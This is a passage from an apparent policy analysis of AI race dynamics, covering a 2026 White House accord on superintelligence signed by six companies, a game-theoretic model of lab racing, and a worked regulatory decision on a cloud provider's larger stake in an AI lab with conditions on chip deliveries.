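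Each lab would still gain by secretly breaking such a rule, so inspectors would need to see how labs use their compute. The model also leaves out developers in other countries, and the rule might not apply to them.

On 29 September 2026 six companies put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to oversee the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution"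 crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish their audits and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much by going faster as before. The audits could still make AI safer, for instance by making safety research more productive. But in his model the labs respond to safer technology by speeding up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

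Askell and colleagues compare two examples of industry self-regulation, the American nuclear industry's inspection body and a chemical industry programme that is generally considered less successful. They suggest the nuclear body may do better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions. The accord has no such backing yet, though its text leaves room for later laws.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) does not list Amazon or Microsoft among the accord's signatories, although both build their own models and own parts of OpenAI and Anthropic. An investment contract could partly fill this gap by requiring the investor and the lab to pass the accord's outside audit, and by delaying the next delivery of chips if the lab fails.

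### A decision worked through

A cloud provider that trains its own models owns 10 percent of a lab and wants to increase its stake to 20 percent. It would also supply enough chips to raise the lab's compute by 40 percent. The provider, the lab and one other developer are level in the race. A regulator has to decide whether to allow the deal.

When ownership is added to Gan's model, the larger stake lowers the provider's racing hurdle from about 7.2 to 6.3 percent a month and delays its own models by just under three months. If all three developers are equally dangerous, that delay offsets an increase of about 50 percent in the lab's compute. If the provider's managers count only half of the stake, it offsets an increase of about 25 percent. The proposed 40 percent increase falls between the two, so the decision depends on facts such as how dangerous each developer is and how much of the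 stake the managers count.

The regulator should ask other suppliers what they could deliver, and when, to find out how many of the chips the lab couldn't get without the deal. If the lab could raise its compute by 25 percent without the deal, the deal adds only about 15 percentage points and reduces the danger under either assumption about the managers. If no other supplier has chips to spare, the deal adds the full 40 percent.

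The effect of an investment depends partly on whether the provider's managers care about the stake. Budget papers and pay agreements are better evidence of this than public statements. If the people who allocate compute ignore the stake, it has no restraining effect, and any additional chips speed up the race.

If the danger comes mainly from the leading developer, the conditions should depend on who is ahead. When the lab is leading, delaying the provider achieves little, and the regulator should be much stricter about the chips. When the provider is leading, delaying it helps more, unless the new chips let the lab catch up.

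The deal's effect on racing depends partly on whether the lab would survive without it. If the lab would otherwise close, the deal keeps a third competitor in the race, which could outweigh the effect of the larger stake.

Suppose the lab is financially secure and level with its rivals, no other supplier has spare chips, and the evidence about the managers is mixed. The regulator could then allow the deal on these conditions:

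1. The provider buys its extra shares from existing shareholders, so the purchase gives the lab no new cash.
2. The shares carry no votes or board seat, and the 20 percent limit includes notes and warrants.
3. The provider keeps the shares, without hedging them, for as long as the chip contract runs. Otherwise it could sell them while the lab kept its extra speed.
4. Chips that raise the lab's compute by 20 percent arrive at once. The rest arrive only after an independent evaluator has confirmed that the lab completed its agreed safety tests.
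5. The lab can buy from other suppliers, and only the provider's capacity planners see its forecasts.
6. The provider reports every quarter how much compute it spends on its own capability research.

The last condition tests the main argument for allowing the larger stake. If the provider's research grows as fast as the provider had planned before the deal, the stake probably isn't restraining that research, and the regulator should withhold the second delivery.

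The lab's board might object to the first condition, since it would rather sell new shares and keep the money. It would have a good case if it could show that the money would pay for safety work the lab couldn't otherwise afford. The provider is more likely to resist the third condition. If it won't commit to keeping the shares, the regulator should assume the stake provides no restraint and judge the chip contract on its own.
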